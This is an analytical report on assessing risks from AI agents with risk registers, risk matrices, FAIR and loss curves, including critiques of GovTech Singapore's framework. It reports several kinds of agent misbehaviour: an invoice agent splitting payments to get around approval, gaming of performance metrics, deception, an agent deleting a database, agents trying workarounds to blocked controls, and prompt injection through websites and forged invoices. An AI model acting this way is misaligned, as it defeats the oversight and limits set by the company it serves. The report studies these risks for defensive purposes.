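GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* suggests that teams assess residual risk by asking how harm could happen despite the controls and where the controls fall short. The framework has no formula for calculating it. For an agent that checks facts, the page identifies sophisticated prompt injection, false information that spreads from one step to the next, and poor judgement of sources as residual risks. The responses are to monitor the agent's activity, collect user feedback and begin with small pilots. These measures are sensible, but risks described only in words are hard to compare with the residual exposure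 of $10,000 a year in the earlier fraud example. A board could not easily add them to other risks or check them against the company's risk appetite.

### A research agent and a coding agent

The paper uses two hypothetical agents to show how a team gets from the full list to the controls it needs. "Researcher" takes a question from a user, clarifies its scope, plans the work, searches the web, and writes a report. "Vibe Coder" lets people with no technical training build web apps by describing them. It writes the code, runs the app for the user to preview, and deploys it to a staging environment, where users can test it before release.

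The team scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. A risk is "relevant", and therefore requires controls, only if it reaches the company's threshold on both scales.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Impact threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood threshold | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

For Researcher, prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact, because its effects could reach beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because attackers have used it in real cases and need no access to the agent. The risk passes both thresholds. The ten relevant risks require 17 controls in total.

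For Vibe Coder, Khoo and colleagues work through the risk that the agent deletes files or database tables. They rate the impact 3 because the app is only in staging, and the likelihood 4 because a coding agent from Replit had already deleted a database. They attribute Vibe Coder's larger number of relevant risks partly to its wider capabilities and partly to its lower likelihood threshold. They do not report how many risks would count as relevant if both agents had the same thresholds, so the separate effects of capabilities and threshold are unknown.

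The totals of 38 and 48 applicable risks do not fit the current register, which lists only 46. The ten relevant risks for Researcher also include numbers 53 and 54. The figures evidently come from a longer draft. According to the paper, Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher, which implies that the draft had 28 component and design risks, plus 10 capability risks for Researcher and 20 for Vibe Coder. The current register has only 18 component and design risks. Khoo and colleagues kept the old totals in the conference version, published in July 2026, although it directs readers to the online register.

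An appendix to the 2025 paper scores Researcher again using the shorter list. Its table has 28 rows, nine of them relevant. The row about missing records of the agent's decisions appears twice with different impact scores, and the row on feedback loops and runaway behaviour is missing. The table is an illustration, but these errors show how easily a long table of scores can go wrong, even when its designers fill it in.

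### How the examples score misalignment

Misalignment matters especially for an agent with delegated authority, because it includes cases like the split invoice. In the appendix, Khoo and colleagues rate Researcher's misalignment risk at 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and mark it "Not Relevant". They reason that a person reads and verifies the reports, and that the task is narrow enough to make other activities unlikely.

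Neither reason is very convincing. The row also covers ignoring constraints and reasoning inconsistently, which an agent can do while staying on task, for example by omitting studies that contradict its conclusion. The assumption that users verify the reports also conflicts with another score in the same appendix. The appendix gives unqualified advice in specialised fields an impact of 4, partly because users are likely to trust what the agent writes. If users trust the agent enough for bad advice to be dangerous, the company can't count on them to catch a misaligned report.

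GovTech Singapore scored its fact-checking agent against an older version of the register, with similar results. Three of the 35 rows describe an agent pursuing the wrong goal. In one, the model satisfies its instructions but violates safety principles. In another, the agent games its performance measures, perhaps by marking every claim "uncertain" to avoid errors. The third concerns deception in pursuit of other goals. GovTech scored all three 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, so it dropped them. Of the six remaining risks, four concern prompt injection and two concern accuracy.

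The low impact scores are reasonable for agents that only read material and write about it. GovTech contrasts fact-checking with financial transactions, where the stakes are higher. The likelihood scores have less support, because neither example mentions a test of how often the agent pursued the wrong goal. On GovTech's scale, a 1 is for events that need a highly unlikely combination of factors, so it would be the wrong score if the invoice agent split an invoice in three of fifty test runs, as in the earlier illustration. A team that copied the published scores without testing would have dismissed the risk.

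### Severe risks that drop out

A risk has to pass both thresholds, so a high impact cannot make up for a moderate likelihood. Under Researcher's thresholds, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 drops out, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 stays.

GovTech Singapore suggests using an impact of 5 for losses above $1 million and 3 for losses between $10,000 and $100,000. Its likelihood scale has descriptions instead of percentages. Suppose that a company takes a likelihood of 3 to mean 10% a year and 4 to mean 40%, and that the two losses would be $2 million and $50,000. The exposures are then:

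- Impact 5, likelihood 3: 10% × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year. The risk drops out.
- Impact 3, likelihood 4: 40% × $50,000 = $20,000 a year. The risk stays.

The team would have to apply controls to the smaller exposure but not to one ten times as large. Even cardinal controls may not be required as a result. Khoo and colleagues describe the component and design elements as the basis of minimum standards for every agent, but in the Researcher example the team has to adopt only the controls attached to relevant risks.

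GovTech's advice to governance teams partly solves the problem. It includes three sample settings for organisations with different appetites for risk, and two of them keep severe risks however unlikely they are.

| Setting | A risk is relevant if | Impact 5, likelihood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Both scores are at least 3, or impact is at least 4 | Stays |
| Moderate | Both scores are at least 3 | Drops out |
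| Aggressive | Impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 | Stays |

Oddly, an online shop on the moderate setting could ignore a risk that an early-stage start-up on the aggressive setting would have to deal with. Adding the exception for an impact of 5 to every setting would fix this with little extra work, since few risks should score that high. It would not help if the team had underrated a severe risk's impact as well as its likelihood.

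### Risks without precedent and risks in combination

GovTech recommends keeping a risk in the register only if academic research or an industry case study supports it. This rule stops the list from growing without limit, and a developer who doubts a row can look up the evidence. It still admits risks that have not yet harmed anyone, because a laboratory demonstration counts as research. But it excludes any failure that nobody has studied or experienced, however plausible.

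Such a failure would also be unlikely to meet the thresholds. GovTech describes a likelihood of 4 partly as "observed in comparable systems", and Researcher's likelihood threshold is 4. In the appendix, Khoo and colleagues score one risk at 2 because it is possible in theory but has no demonstrated failures. They make an exception for controversial content, which they score at 4 without systematic evidence because it is easy to produce.

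GovTech Singapore also encourages developers to look beyond the list by imagining the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. A company could list these scenarios separately in its register, label them as having no precedent, and set a date for the next review. This would fit the AI RMF, which allows for risks that an organisation cannot yet measure.

Another difficulty is that the register ties each capability risk to a single capability. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge, under residual risk, that two or more capabilities can interact to create further risks. Adding a row for every pair would soon make the register unwieldy, since the thirteen capabilities make 78 pairs and Vibe Coder's seven make 21.

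The forged invoice from the first example is a risk of this kind. One row covers prompt injection through malicious files, and another covers unauthorised transactions. A team that scored the file risk by itself might give it a low impact, because reading an invoice does no harm unless the agent can also pay it. A practical compromise would be to examine only pairs of capabilities in which one brings in outside material and the other can spend money, delete data or send messages. The invoice agent has one such pair, reading files and making payments.

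### Consistency across many agents

GovTech Singapore defends the framework mainly by arguing that it works at scale. Nobody, it argues, can study every deployment, new capability and change of configuration in depth, although an expert who studied an agent that way would probably find risks that the register omits. With a common list, developers without security training can assess their own agents, a central team can check the results, and managers can see which risks recur across the organisation. GovTech concedes that the framework is not comprehensive.

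The agency has also built software for this purpose, described in *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025). The tool takes an agent's description or code and suggests which capabilities the agent has. It then looks up the matching risks in the register, and a language model drafts impact and likelihood scores with reasons. The user reviews the result at each stage and can change it. When the central team updates the register, every later assessment uses the new version.

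In a small internal trial, participants from governance and engineering teams used the tool on real agents that GovTech was considering for deployment. They rated it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them said it more than halved assessment time. One participant found that it had missed a capability. These results are opinions from a survey after the task, and the trial did not report whether two teams would give the same agent the same scores. The case for consistency therefore rests more on the shared list and procedure than on evidence about the scores. Foo and colleagues leave that evidence, and a test of whether the register contains the right risks and controls, to future work.

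The argument about scale still holds for an organisation with hundreds of agents, most of them doing routine work. A shared list will remind teams to consider prompt injection, excessive permissions and missing logs. The argument is weaker for the few agents that can move large sums or delete important data, because a company can study those closely. It could use the register for all its agents and add an in-depth assessment, such as STPA, for any with a potential impact of 5. GovTech expects an organisation to spend six to twelve months adapting the framework, including trials on two or three real systems, so the organisation has time to decide which agents need the extra work.

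### How common are these registers?

It is unclear how many organisations list their agents in a risk register, and no independent survey from 2026 with a figure was found. EY's *How can AI build resilience for the risks* draws on an April and May 2025 survey of 1,200 risk professionals at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The survey concentrated on how risk departments use AI in their own work and gave no figure for registers that include agents. GovTech itself was still working on ways to track the agents that public officers use in 2026. Its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, wanted a registry to provide "better visibility and security", according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*.

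## Can likelihood and impact scores rate an agent that chooses its own steps?

Once a team has chosen its rows, it usually scores them with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, impact on the other, and a priority or colour in each cell. Many companies number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, includes this method. In its example, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% and 5 means one above 90%, while an impact of 5 covers a death or a loss above $10 million.

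Risk analysts criticised risk matrices long before companies had AI agents. Their objections apply to any risk in a register, such as a flood or a lawsuit. Agents cause further problems that would remain even if a company replaced its matrix with something better.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Take a scale on which impact rises tenfold at each level.

| Level | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
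|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 2 | 5% | $100,000 |
| 3 | 20% | $1 million |
| 4 | 50% | $10 million |
| 5 | 90% | $100 million |

A risk with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2 scores 10. So does a risk with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5. Their expected losses are far apart:

- Likelihood 5, impact 2: 90% × $100,000 = $90,000 a year.
- Likelihood 2, impact 5: 5% × $100 million = $5 million a year.

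The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without showing how far apart they are. On this scale, an impact of 5 is 10,000 times an impact of 1, not five times. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a report on quality checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that multiplying such ratings has no formal validity. Nor do statements such as "twice the risk" or averages of several people's scores.

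A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calls "range compression" in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

| Likelihood level | Impact level | Score | Expected loss a year |
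|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | $90,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $1 million |

The scores rank the four risks in the exact reverse of their true order, so a company would do better to rank them at random. Cox says risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent risks tend to be small and severe ones rare. This pattern is common, according to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs. The invoice agent's risks also follow this pattern, since small payment errors are much more likely than a whole day of large fraudulent payments.

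Adding the two levels would sometimes work better. If each level on both axes were the same multiple of the level below, the sums would rank expected losses correctly, because adding levels would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying likelihood and impact. On the scale above, impact rises tenfold at each step, but likelihood rises by a factor that varies from 1.8 to 5. The four risks would get sums of 7, 6, 6 and 6, and the smallest risk would still rank highest.

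### Colours instead of scores

Some companies skip the arithmetic and colour the cells green for risks they accept, yellow for those they watch and red for those that need action. Cox worked out which colourings are logically consistent. At minimum, every risk in a red cell must have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green one. Cox also requires that a steady rise in likelihood and impact never takes a risk straight from green to red, and that risks with equal expected losses share a colour as far as a grid allows.

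These conditions rule out most matrices. A line through all the points with the same expected loss, such as a 20% chance of losing $500,000 and a 50% chance of losing $200,000, slopes downwards because a larger impact needs a smaller likelihood to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the line cuts across them. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, some points in the green cell lie above the line and some in the red cell lie below it, so some risks rated green have a larger expected loss than some rated red.

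Eight to Late shows that only one colouring of a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours meets Cox's conditions. The bottom row and the left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A risk in the lowest likelihood row is therefore green however severe it is, because the row includes likelihoods down to zero and so includes risks with almost no expected loss. A company that wants rare catastrophes to appear in red must either drop Cox's conditions or divide the low likelihoods more finely.

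### Later critics and a partial defence

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (JPT, 2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that promote risk matrices. Five of the papers number the levels downwards, so that 1 is the worst, and this choice alone can change a ranking. If the company in the example reversed its numbering, the $1 million risk would move from fourth place to second. The reviewers also point out that a top impact level of "above $20 million" puts a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion one, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil well blowout. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

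Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 faults and recommends abandoning matrices for fully quantitative methods. Cox was milder, concluding that companies should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. One of those judgements is how to rate an uncertain impact. If a failure might cost $10,000 or $10 million, two careful people can choose different levels without either being wrong.

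*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well members of the British public could read matrices, which defenders value for showing many risks at a glance. In the first of two online experiments, people with a standard matrix were no better at comparing flood risks than people with a short paragraph of text. The second experiment, with 1,273 participants, compared two sets of labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before, yet average scores were 7.61 out of 18 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the 1-to-625 labels.

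The new labels cost nothing, so a company that keeps its matrix should probably adopt something like them. But the experiments measured comprehension, not whether risk managers make better decisions. A sensible compromise is to show the risks on a matrix but rank them by expected loss wherever figures exist. This would address most of the faults described so far, but the company still has to find the figures, which is much harder when the risks come from an agent.

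### A rare error that is almost certain

Suppose the invoice agent sends the wrong amount, or pays the wrong supplier, once in every 100,000 payments. Most people would call that rare. But the agent makes 730,000 payments a year:

730,000 ÷ 100,000 = 7.3 expected errors a year

If each payment goes wrong independently of the others, the chance of a year without any errors is

(1 − 0.00001)^730,000 ≈ 0.07%

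That leaves a 99.9% chance of at least one. The same agent can receive almost any likelihood level, depending on the period.

| Period | Payments | Expected errors | Chance of at least one | Nearest level on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 1 |
| One day | 2,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 1 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 0.6 | 45% | 4 |
| One year | 730,000 | 7.3 | 99.9% | 5 |

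A clerk who handles 10,000 invoices a year with the same error rate would make one such mistake in ten years. "Rare" fairly describes the clerk's mistakes, but it would be badly wrong for the agent's. Conventional high-volume software has always had this problem, and agents extend it to tasks that companies are used to thinking about one employee at a time.

NIST's rule that every likelihood in a register must cover the same period removes the ambiguity, but a probability still cannot exceed 100%. An agent that makes 73 mistakes a year therefore gets the same score of 5 as one that makes 7.3. The exposure figure can also be wrong. If an average error costs $2,000 and staff multiply that by the 99.9% likelihood, they get $1,998 a year, but the expected loss is 7.3 × $2,000 = $14,600.

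NIST distinguishes between the loss from one event (the single loss expectancy) and the total for a year (the annualised loss expectancy), and warns that a moderate event every week may be a larger risk than a rare major one. For an agent that repeats a task thousands of times, the register row should therefore give the expected number of events a year, not the probability of at least one. That number is still only an average, and if errors occur in batches with a shared cause, some years will have none and others dozens.

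### Evidence that goes out of date

The company also needs evidence for the figure of one error in 100,000 payments. At that error rate, 300,000 payments in a row would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. The company therefore needs about 300,000 error-free payments to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. At 2,000 payments a day, that takes 150 days.

In those five months, the provider may replace the model, and the company may reword the agent's instructions or connect it to another tool. Any of these changes can alter how the agent behaves, in which case part of the count comes from an agent the company no longer uses. Programs with fixed steps change too, but their engineers can often work out which functions an update affects. Adding a sentence about late fees to a language model's instructions might change how the agent treats credit notes, and nobody could be sure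 without testing.

Tests are faster than waiting for real payments, but less precise. In the earlier illustration, the agent split a large invoice in three of fifty test runs, which gives an estimate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. If 200 large invoices a year arrive while the approver is away, the company should expect 12 to be split, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 34. The tests also have to resemble real working conditions, and someone has to repeat them after each change.

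A company can keep this manageable by fixing the model version for as long as the provider allows and testing any replacement before it handles money. Results from the previous version can still give some guidance on the new one. NIST mentions Bayesian analysis, which starts with an estimate based on existing evidence and updates it as new data arrive. The company has to judge how much weight to give the old results. The row should at least record which version the estimate describes.

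### An agent that responds to its controls

Most risk calculations assume that a control leaves the source of a risk unchanged, which is wrong for burglars and may be wrong for agents. Terrorism researchers have argued about this assumption for years. The usual formula in their field is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In this formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the literature still defines terrorism risk by these three elements. Guidance for companies uses the formula too. In a ransomware example, NIST multiplies a 70% chance that criminals target a health database by a 30% chance that they succeed, and gets a 21% chance of losing between $1.3 million and $2.5 million.

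In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox objects that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Criminals may well choose databases that look easy to break into, so the 70% and the 30% could rise together. Cox also argues that it is a mistake to assign a probability to an intelligent opponent's action without modelling how the opponent would adapt to the defence.

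*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this can lead to a bad decision. An attacker can strike target A, with a 30% chance of success, or target B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. A conventional analysis puts all the protection on B because an attack there is more likely to succeed. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and switches to A if it would not. Protecting only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000.

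Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that such toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. He added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their example does not show how often the formula misleads people in practice. A company with a small risk team could reasonably share Ezell's doubt about whether the alternatives would work on real problems.

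An agent resembles Brown and Cox's attacker in how it searches. When the payment system refuses a request, the agent can read the error message, look up the limit and try something else. Suppose that any one way round a control has a 10% chance of working. A risk manager who enters 10% has assumed a single attempt. If the agent tries five different ways, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

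1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The comparison with terrorists fails in other respects. An agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer a more harmful route, whereas a terrorist chooses a target for the damage an attack would do. The agent's workarounds are also fairly predictable, since they will mostly involve the controls that stop it from finishing its task. The company can run the agent hundreds of times with a control on and off, which is impossible with a terrorist. It can also give the agent an acceptable way to finish, such as a second approver for stuck invoices.

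Cox's argument does apply in full to prompt injection, because a human attacker is using the agent. The sample row for the forged invoices assumed that telephone checks would cut the likelihood of fraud from 25% to 5% a year. Fraudsters might respond by printing their own telephone number on the invoice, hoping a clerk will call it. If that brought the likelihood back up to 15%, the checks would save $20,000 a year but cost $30,000. They pay for themselves only if they keep the likelihood at 10% or below.

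Cox instead proposes planning on two levels, where the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss. A company could do a modest version of this by testing its agent under several combinations of controls, letting it try workarounds under each, and comparing the results. Each likelihood in the register would then apply to one agent under one set of controls, and the row should name both.

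### Impact depends on permissions

People usually estimate impact by thinking about the activity and what normally goes wrong with it. This works for a clerk, who pays invoices slowly. For an agent, the upper limit comes from its permissions and from how long it takes someone to stop it:

largest loss = limit per payment × payments a day × days until someone stops the agent

The $200,000 impact in the sample row equals twenty payments, which the agent can make in about 14 minutes if it works evenly around the clock. The estimate therefore holds only if very few of the payments are fraudulent or staff react within 15 minutes. If every payment were fraudulent and nobody noticed until the next day, the loss could reach $20 million. The impact would then rise from about level 2 to level 4 on the scale used earlier, even though the agent's task had not changed.

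It is better to record both a likely loss and a maximum loss in each row than to enter only the worst case, which would give almost any agent with access to money a top score. The maximum holds only while the agent stays within its permissions, and the company's bank balance may make the real limit lower.

The ceiling is also the easiest of these numbers to change. A cap of $500,000 on the agent's total daily payments would cut the largest one-day loss by a factor of 40, without the company having to predict the agent's behaviour. Participants in experiments by Sutherland and colleagues slightly preferred reducing the impact of a flood to reducing its likelihood. Companies that use agents have good reason to share that preference, because the likelihood of a loss is so uncertain.

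### Ranges, frequencies and curves

Most of the proposed repairs replace scores with amounts of money. Three-point estimation is the simplest. An expert gives a best case, a most likely case and a worst case, and a common formula gives the middle one four times the weight of the others:

estimate = (best + 4 × most likely + worst) ÷ 6

In NIST's phishing example, the best-case, most likely and worst-case losses are $35,000, $50,000 and $80,000, and the estimate is $52,500. The guide divides the gap between best and worst by six to get the standard deviation, which should be $7,500 and would put 68% of outcomes between $45,000 and $60,000. NIST instead prints a range of $39,000 to $66,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of $13,500, so anyone who copies the example should redo the arithmetic.

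The formula suits losses of broadly similar size. For fraud against the invoice agent, the three figures might be $10,000, $200,000 and $20 million, giving an estimate of about $3.5 million. The worst case accounts for nearly all of that, because the formula gives it a sixth of the weight however unlikely it is. The three figures are still useful when staff record them separately, because they show how uncertain the estimate is, which helps with an agent whose failure rate may change next month.

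FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a method for breaking a risk into parts that people can estimate. It separates how often losses occur in a year from how much each one costs. The frequency has two parts of its own: how often a threatening event happens and how likely it is to cause a loss. For the split invoice, the threatening event is a large invoice that arrives while the approver is away. Suppose that a person would have refused 2% of the invoices that the agent splits, and that the average invoice is for $14,000:

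- Threatening events: 200 a year.
- Split invoices: 200 × 6% = 12 a year.
- Payments that a person would have refused: 12 × 2% = 0.24 a year.
- Expected loss: 0.24 × $14,000 = $3,360 a year.

Because FAIR counts events, it gives likelihood a clear unit. It also shows which part of the estimate is weakest, here the 6%. The result is surprisingly small, and a company might reasonably spend its money elsewhere, unless an auditor or regulator cares about the missing approval for its own sake. Cox's objection still applies, because FAIR multiplies the frequency of attempts by the chance that they succeed. If a new control changed how often the agent tried a workaround, both figures would need revising.

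A loss exceedance curve shows the chance that a year's losses will be larger than any given amount. Analysts usually produce it by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out the year many thousands of times with random values drawn from the estimates. A simple case needs no simulation. Suppose that the invoice agent has three independent sources of loss:

- 7.3 ordinary errors a year, at $2,000 each.
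- A 25% chance of a $200,000 fraud.
- A 1% chance of a disastrous day that costs the most the permissions allow.

| Loss in a year | Chance of losing more, without a daily cap | Chance of losing more, with a $500,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 26% | 26% |
| $1 million | 1% | Practically zero |
| Expected loss | $264,600 | $69,600 |

Three-quarters of the expected loss without a cap comes from the one-in-a-hundred day. A single average would hide this, and a score would hide it even more. A board can also compare the table directly with its risk appetite, such as a rule that the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year must stay below 0.5%. Of these methods, the curve best shows an impact that depends on permissions, but its accuracy depends on its inputs, and the 1% in this example is an assumption.

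### Scores made for agents

Other researchers have kept scores but designed them for agents. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a method for scoring an agent's actions one at a time, if necessary just before the agent takes them. A language model identifies the relevant circumstances and rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. The software then multiplies the weighted average of these ratings by 100. With the sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person. In the worked example, an agent is about to submit personal details to an unfamiliar website. The action scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user first.

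Averages can hide a serious problem. Suppose an action scores the maximum of 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 on four other dimensions, all with equal weight. The average gives a score of 28, so a company that applied only the sample thresholds would approve the action automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this and add a measure of how concentrated the risk is. The action would score 72 out of 100 for concentration, and they advise reviewing the outliers in such cases.

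Scoring one action at a time can also miss the split invoice, because each $7,000 payment looks ordinary on its own. AURA stores past actions and reuses the earlier score when a new action matches one exactly. Unless the company includes recent payments to the same supplier among the circumstances, the second payment could go through because it reuses the first one's score.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the whole agent on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the number of systems it can reach, how widely a failure could spread, and whether people can undo it. Each dimension gets a 1, 2 or 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. This "critical dimension" rule is meant to prevent a high risk from being averaged away. For example, a decision-support system with an average of 1.42 is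 in the highest tier because it handles regulated data.

The framework also calculates the average, but the average never changes the tier. An agent can average 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2, and a score of 2 already puts the agent in the middle tier.

TrustX ARC deals with impact better than most scores because it rates agents by what they have the power to do. It avoids the difficulties of estimating likelihood by leaving likelihood out. However, it introduces a new form of range compression. An agent that can spend $50 and one that can send $20 million a day both have full authority to execute transactions, so both belong in the top tier. Of the seven example agents, four are in the top tier, three are in the middle and none is in the lowest.

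The score also depends on who assigns it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a transaction agent that can make purchases and payments scores 1 for authority to act, the level for agents that only read or advise. By their definitions it should probably score 3, which would move it from the middle tier to the top. They also call the result a snapshot and advise repeating the assessment when the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

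### Which repair solves which problem?

No single method covers everything, but several of them work well together.

| Problem | Most useful repair | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Scores compress or reverse the ranking | Any estimate in money | Harms that are hard to price |
| The unit of likelihood is unclear | FAIR's count of events a year | Errors that arrive in batches |
| The frequency is unstable | Ranges, with new tests after each change | Deciding how far old results still apply |
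| The likelihood depends on the controls | Tests under each set of controls | Human attackers, who cannot be tested |
| Permissions determine the largest impact | A loss exceedance curve, or TrustX ARC as a quick first check | Estimating the chance of the worst case |

Little evidence from actual losses supports any of these repairs. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate AURA with one case and do not compare its scores with later harm. Liu and colleagues also present their ratings as illustrations. Brown and Cox object that nobody has shown that the threat formula does better than random choice. It is unclear whether anyone has compared FAIR estimates or loss exceedance curves for agents with the losses that followed. NIST recommends comparing forecasts with results, a routine practice in finance, but says that cybersecurity teams rarely do it.

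Companies could borrow a method from weather forecasters. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) ties each cell of a matrix to a stated probability, so that people can score a forecast once they know what happened. In an example about rainfall in Sydney, the forecaster receives 0.5 penalty points, while one who had rated every level of severe rain "unlikely", and so issued no warning, would have received 1.8. Matrices with clearly defined levels can therefore be checked as strictly as any other forecast.

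The company can quickly test a forecast of the invoice agent's frequent errors. If it forecasts 7.3 errors a year and finds 20 in the first year, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, since independent errors at that rate would produce 20 or more less than once in 10,000 years. Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to test. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the true likelihood is 1% a year, and still 60% if it is 5%. The company would therefore learn very little from such a decade about which figure was right, and it will have replaced the agent many times by then. It can, however, check the $500,000 daily cap in an afternoon by submitting test payments until the system refuses one.

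## What does a register miss when many agents fail for the same reason?

A $500,000 daily cap limits the damage that one agent can do. If a company gives each of its 200 agents this cap, the caps will work well as long as the agents fail at different times. But if a faulty model update affects all of them, the company could lose $100 million in one day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason.

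Even if the likelihood in every row of the register is correct, the rows do not show whether the failures would happen together.

### The same average, but very different bad years

If each of the 200 agents has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and each failure costs $50,000, the company should expect an average of 200 × 1% = 2 failures a year, costing $100,000 in total. The chance of a very bad year depends on how the failures are related, even though the average does not.

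If the agents fail independently, the chance of exactly k failures in a year is

C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 200. Adding up the chances of ten or more failures gives 0.004%, or about 1 in 25,000. If every failure instead comes from one shared cause, the company has a 99% chance of a year with no failures and a 1% chance that all 200 agents fail, at a cost of $10 million.

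Most companies are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause. Each year, that cause has a 0.1% chance of making all 200 agents fail, and each agent also has about a 0.9% chance of failing by itself.

| | Independent | One-tenth shared | Wholly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no failures | 13% | 16% | 99% |
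| Chance of ten or more | 0.004% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

In the mixed case, the shared cause accounts for a tenth of the average loss, but it makes a year with ten or more failures about 25 times as likely as it would be if the agents failed independently.

All three cases produce the same register of 200 rows, each with a likelihood of 1% and an impact of $50,000. No formula applied to those rows can distinguish the cases. A Monte Carlo simulation alone doesn't help either, because if the analyst draws each agent's failures separately, the results will look like the independent case even when all the agents depend on one fragile part.

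### What happens when risk officers merge the rows

A board will not read 200 rows about agents, so risk officers combine similar rows for the enterprise register. NIST's guide to this work, *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), also advises them to give each row an ID that leads back to its source and to find out why departments sometimes treat the same risk differently.

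The guide leaves the method of combining estimates to each enterprise, but suggests three-point estimation as an example. The lowest estimate becomes the best case, the highest becomes the worst case, and the mean of the others becomes the most likely case. Suppose that the owners of the 200 agents gave slightly different estimates. With the usual three-point formula, the merged row would look like this:

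| | Lowest | Mean of the other 198 | Highest | Merged row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 1.25% |
| Impact | $20,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $70,000 |

The merged row's exposure is 1.25% × $70,000 = $875 a year, while the original rows had a combined exposure of roughly $100,000. The merged row describes one typical agent, and its worst case of $200,000 is the worst that any owner expected from a single agent. The row omits both the number of agents and the $10 million loss.

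The guide also allows risk officers to add up the exposures, which would be better here. The sum would preserve the average loss of about $100,000 a year, but a board could not tell from it whether to expect a couple of failures in a typical year or a $10 million loss once a century.

Merging rows also removes a useful clue. Two hundred nearly identical rows suggest that the agents may have been built the same way, and so may fail for the same reason. Before combining the rows, a risk officer has a good opportunity to ask what the agents have in common.

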